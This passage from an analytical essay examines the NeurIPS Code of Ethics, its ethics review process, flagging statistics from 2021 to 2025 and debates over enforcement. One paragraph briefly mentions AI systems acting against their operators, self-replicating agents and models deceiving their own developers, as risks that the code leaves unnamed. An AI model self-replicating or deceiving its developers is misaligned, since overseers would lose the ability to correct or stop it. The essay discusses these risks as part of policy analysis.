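This is fair to individual authors, who cannot answer for everything built on their work, but it does much less about the cumulative effect. The team with the vehicle detector could follow the guidelines by replacing the armoured vehicles in its dataset with tractors. That would withhold a ready-made targeting dataset, but someone could still retrain the detector on tanks.

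Evidence from computer vision suggests that the cumulative effect is large. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference to more than 23,000 patents that followed from them. Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), the number of papers contributing to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans. The researchers also noted that papers tended to obscure this, for example by describing people as "objects".

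Some of the fivefold rise presumably reflects the growth of the field, and a patent does not show that anyone deployed the technology. The papers also came from a different conference. Still, if nine in ten papers extract data about people, many authors who call their method general could have seen a fairly direct path from it to surveillance.

### Harms missing from the code

Unlike the code, the 2023 guidelines include harm to people's livelihoods, for instance through automation or closer surveillance of workers. Researchers who build a system that replaces call centre staff might therefore face questions from a reviewer, yet they could truthfully declare that they conform with the code. NeurIPS may have wanted to avoid a clause that would apply to almost any useful technology, although the environment clause, which mentions "increasing societal consumption", is about as broad.

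The code also covers accidents and side effects, but it does not name loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. The safety and security clauses would arguably apply to a paper that made AI agents better at copying themselves to other computers, but its authors would have to make that connection themselves. The deception clause concerns people who use a system to deceive others and does not mention a model that deceives its own developers.

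Under the guidelines, reviewers should consider whether someone could "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. Vishwarupe and colleagues would go further and apply their disclosure rules to any paper that reports tests for self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the tests found.

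## How ethics review applies the code, and how researchers responded

Most NeurIPS papers get no ethics review. Ethics reviewers read a paper only if a technical reviewer or area chair flags a possible violation of the code, and they can only advise.

### A flagged paper in 2026

In 2026, technical reviewers worked from 29 May to 25 June, according to the NeurIPS datasets track guidelines, which follow the main track's timeline. Suppose a team submits a paper on a face recognition system trained on 100,000 faces collected from public web pages. A reviewer notices that nobody in the photos agreed to take part and flags the paper on the review form. If no reviewer does, the area chair should, since NeurIPS makes area chairs responsible for ensuring that questionable papers are flagged.

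Ethics reviewers take up to five papers each. The main round ran from 6 to 20 July, and a second period for late requests stayed open until 13 August. In its 2024 instructions, NeurIPS asks reviewers to treat the flag as a claim to confirm or refute. They also look for problems that the technical reviewer missed, judge whether the authors' safeguards are sufficient and suggest others. They may conclude that there is no problem, and should consider whether a concern depends on cultural context. An ethics reviewer might accept that the team could not trace 100,000 people, but recommend sharing the dataset only with researchers who agree to conditions on its use.

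The authors see the ethics reviews without the reviewers' names and can reply. They may not submit a revised paper at this stage, so they can only promise to restrict access. The technical reviewers and area chair then weigh the ethics reviews along with everything else. NeurIPS allows the program chairs to reject a paper on ethical grounds "in extreme cases", however good the science. They would probably not reject this one over clauses that only say "should". NeurIPS says that when they have rejected papers on these grounds in the past, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

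A paper can also be rejected over ethics without the program chairs stepping in. In 2020 reviewers had to keep ethical concerns out of their scores. NeurIPS now lets those concerns affect scores. Its 2026 review form gives "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of what merits a 1, the lowest overall score, and reserves the top two scores for papers without any. A reviewer troubled by the faces could therefore give the paper a 1, and the area chair might reject it because of its scores. A count of rejections on ethical grounds would not include that rejection.

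Outsiders would also have trouble finding it, because NeurIPS publishes the technical reviews of every accepted paper but lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews. Luccioni and colleagues saw a clear educational benefit in publishing them, but feared that doing so could attract unhelpful public attention during the review process.

### Penalties

The text adopted in 2023 names rejection as the only sanction, but in the 2026 handbook NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate compliance at any time, even after publication. Penalties may include "revoking the paper's publication status", removal from the reviewing system, sharing the offenders' identities with other conferences and sanctions at future NeurIPS conferences.

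In an earlier version of the handbook, V2026.1, NeurIPS placed this passage under the Code of Ethics but claimed the right to investigate breaches of the Code of Conduct. It was therefore unclear whether a team that underpaid its annotators risked these penalties. V2026.3 refers to the Code of Ethics instead. Oddly, NeurIPS still threatens to inform the home institutions of "the colluding parties". That phrase also appears in the handbook's rule against collusion between authors and reviewers, so someone probably copied it from there.

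A more serious gap is that the passage on the Code of Ethics doesn't promise the accused a chance to reply, whereas people accused of plagiarism or collusion can respond before the program chairs decide. Authors can answer an ethics review, but that doesn't help them if an investigation starts a year after publication. NeurIPS should state that it will hear them in such cases, as it presumably would anyway.

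### What reviewers flagged, 2021 to 2025

The 2020 pilot covered only 13 papers. The later figures come from retrospectives by each year's chairs and from press fact sheets.

| Year | Tracks | Submissions | Flagged | Share | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Main | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | Main | 10,411 | 419 | 4.0% | 128 |
| 2023 | Main | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% | 396 |
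| 2024 | Main and datasets | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 | Main | 21,575 | Not given | Not given | 641 |

Few flags led to a rejection on ethical grounds. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2021 the program chairs accepted eight main-track papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight were eventually accepted. The chairs rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. The datasets track also rejected a paper, partly for ethical reasons.

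Flagged papers nevertheless did worse than others. NeurIPS accepted 16% of them, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew them more often. Ethical concerns do not explain all of this, since some reviewers flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, such as poorly presented results.

Ethics reviewers often disagreed with each other. In 2021, they disagreed about whether there was an ethical issue in about 26% of papers with two ethics reviews. At least one reviewer saw no issue in 61% of these papers, and in 42% of those the other reviewer did see one. If they had answered at random but reported issues at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on about half. Their agreement was closer to chance on whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. They disagreed about this on about 35% of papers, compared with 46% expected by chance.

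Reviewers were far less consistent in deciding which papers to flag. In an experiment, 882 submissions went to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers, about 13% of each list, were on both. Two random lists of that length would have shared fewer than one paper on average, so the overlap was probably not due to chance alone, but whether a paper got an ethics review depended mostly on who reviewed it.

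Late in the 2021 review, the chairs tried to catch what reviewers had missed by searching submissions for withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces or voices. Luccioni and colleagues ran a similar search in 2022. Such searches work for topics with a distinctive vocabulary, but they would not find a team that had underpaid its annotators.

Luccioni and colleagues also received many flags that appeared unnecessary. Of the 419 main-track papers flagged in 2022, 115 came without any category of concern. The chairs checked all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103, about a quarter of all the flagged papers.

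### The code's first year

In 2023, reviewers could for the first time cite a breach of the Code of Ethics as their reason for flagging a paper, and they did so for 53 of the 395 flagged main-track papers. This is 13.4%, but NeurIPS (2023) reports 14.6% because it divided by 362, its total for 2022. The same error inflates the year's other percentages. Concerns about discrimination, bias and fairness applied to 31% of flagged papers rather than the reported 34%, though 31% is still more than double the 13% reported for 2022.

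Even the correct share is surprisingly low, since almost any valid ethical concern should count as a possible breach of the code. The form listed the code beside seven other areas, such as privacy and legal compliance, and reviewers probably ticked whichever label seemed most specific. The count of 53 papers is therefore weak evidence of how often authors broke the code.

The 2023 chairs thought researchers were taking ethics more seriously, because the share of flagged submissions had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77% across both tracks, and from 25% to 11% in the datasets track.

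A change to the review form makes the apparent fall in the main-track flagging rate between 2022 and 2023 hard to accept. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without naming an area of concern, and NeurIPS counts 80 main-track papers where they did. In 2023 they had to name at least one. Without those 80 papers, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% to 3.2%. Luccioni and colleagues counted 419 flagged main-track papers in 2022, whereas NeurIPS counted 362. Leaving out the 115 papers without a category from the higher count gives a 2022 rate of 2.9%, still below the 2023 rate. Some reviewers would no doubt have picked an area if the form had required it, so the true trend is unclear. The fall in the datasets track was larger and is harder to attribute to the new form, though the two retrospectives differ on that track as well.

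The following year the overall rate rose to 5.48% (NeurIPS, 2024). The rate probably depends heavily on the form, the instructions and the mix of topics. That seems a more likely explanation for the rise than researchers suddenly becoming less careful, which the 2023 chairs' reasoning would imply.

The NeurIPS fact sheet for 2025 lists 641 ethics reviewers but doesn't say how many papers were flagged (NeurIPS, 2025). Consistent flagging had probably become harder by then. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes a conference that had more than doubled in size since 2020, with many first-time area chairs and new topics that even experienced reviewers struggled to cover.

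### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues examined whether ethics review improves papers, which totals cannot show. They studied 2021, when the ethics guidelines were new and the code did not yet exist. They read a random 30% of the impact statements they had found in that year's papers (231 statements) and all 96 publicly available ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers.

Authors named harms much more often than they addressed them. Only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce harm, and five (2.2%) put one into practice. One of the five addressed the environmental harm of training large models with an algorithm that needed less computation. More than a third of the statements discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about negative effects. Many authors shifted responsibility for harms to practitioners, later research or their whole subfield. One team wrote that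 clustering methods in general can raise fairness and privacy issues, but that its own paper should not raise new ones.

Ethics reviewers recommended adding text in 66.7% of reviews and removing material in 6.3% (six reviews). In one of those six, the reviewer advised a team to drop or replace its experiments on predicting whether people were attractive. In about half of all reviews, reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27.1% they asked for steps to reduce it.

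In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer treated the problem as one for the whole field, and sometimes used this as a reason to let the paper through. One reviewer argued that responsibility for using two questionable image datasets should not fall on "a single set of authors". That is fair to the team, but if every ethics reviewer reasoned this way, nobody would have to stop using the datasets.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and whenever a suggestion applied, they were open to adopting at least part of it. One team agreed to replace the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset and said it had used it "simply because" an earlier conference paper had.

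These results probably make the process look better than it was. The sample includes every accepted paper that had an ethics review, but the reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public. Authors replied to 58% of the reviews that Liu and colleagues could read, while Bengio and colleagues, who could see all 452, found that 31% received a reply. The missing reviews may also include the harshest ones. A reply also doesn't show that authors made the changes they promised. Liu and colleagues note that the organisers checked the changes before acceptance only when acceptance was conditional.

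### Education or enforcement

Most of the published debate is about the 2020 statement, the ethics guidelines and the review process rather than the adopted code. In 2022 both technical and ethics reviewers complained to Luccioni and colleagues that they did not understand what the ethics flag was for. More than 112 main-track papers arrived with a flag but no explanation, so the ethics reviewers had to guess what was wrong. People asked for worked examples, a compulsory comment box and regular office hours, and found the guidelines too general to settle actual disputes.

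The review chairs of 2021 and 2022 saw ethics review mainly as education. The pilot had sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers only if their technical reviews were strong. Bengio and colleagues sent every flagged paper, even those with no chance of acceptance, because they thought all authors could learn from the feedback. This required recruiting many more ethics reviewers. A 2025 University of Washington course also uses the reviews for teaching, by having students write an ethics review of a paper and then compare it with the official one from NeurIPS.

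The record on flagging also supports the chairs' caution. If a second committee would usually have let the same paper pass, it is unfair to punish its authors for getting stricter reviewers.

Authors have little reason to redesign a study if the worst likely outcome of an ethics review is a request for another paragraph. The review also comes after they have collected the data, when changes are hardest to make. A real risk of rejection could influence them earlier. NeurIPS has already used rejection as a penalty for other conduct. In 2025 the program chairs rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, according to NeurIPS. That is more papers than the main track rejected on ethical grounds in 2020 and 2021 combined. Vishwarupe and colleagues also favour firmer rules, at least for safety claims.

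Enforcement should probably differ from clause to clause. Program chairs could enforce the rules on minimum pay and dataset licences fairly consistently if authors had to report the facts, and a keyword search already finds many withdrawn datasets. Punishing authors for not considering a risk makes much less sense when two ethics reviewers may not agree that the risk exists. However, NeurIPS does not limit the new penalties in its 2026 handbook to the clauses that use "must".

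### Uptake elsewhere

Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. This is the organisers' own account, and it predates the adopted code. Unlike a conference, these institutions can review a project before approving it.

Among conferences, ICML borrowed from the code itself, while ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, followed ICLR's code in 2026.
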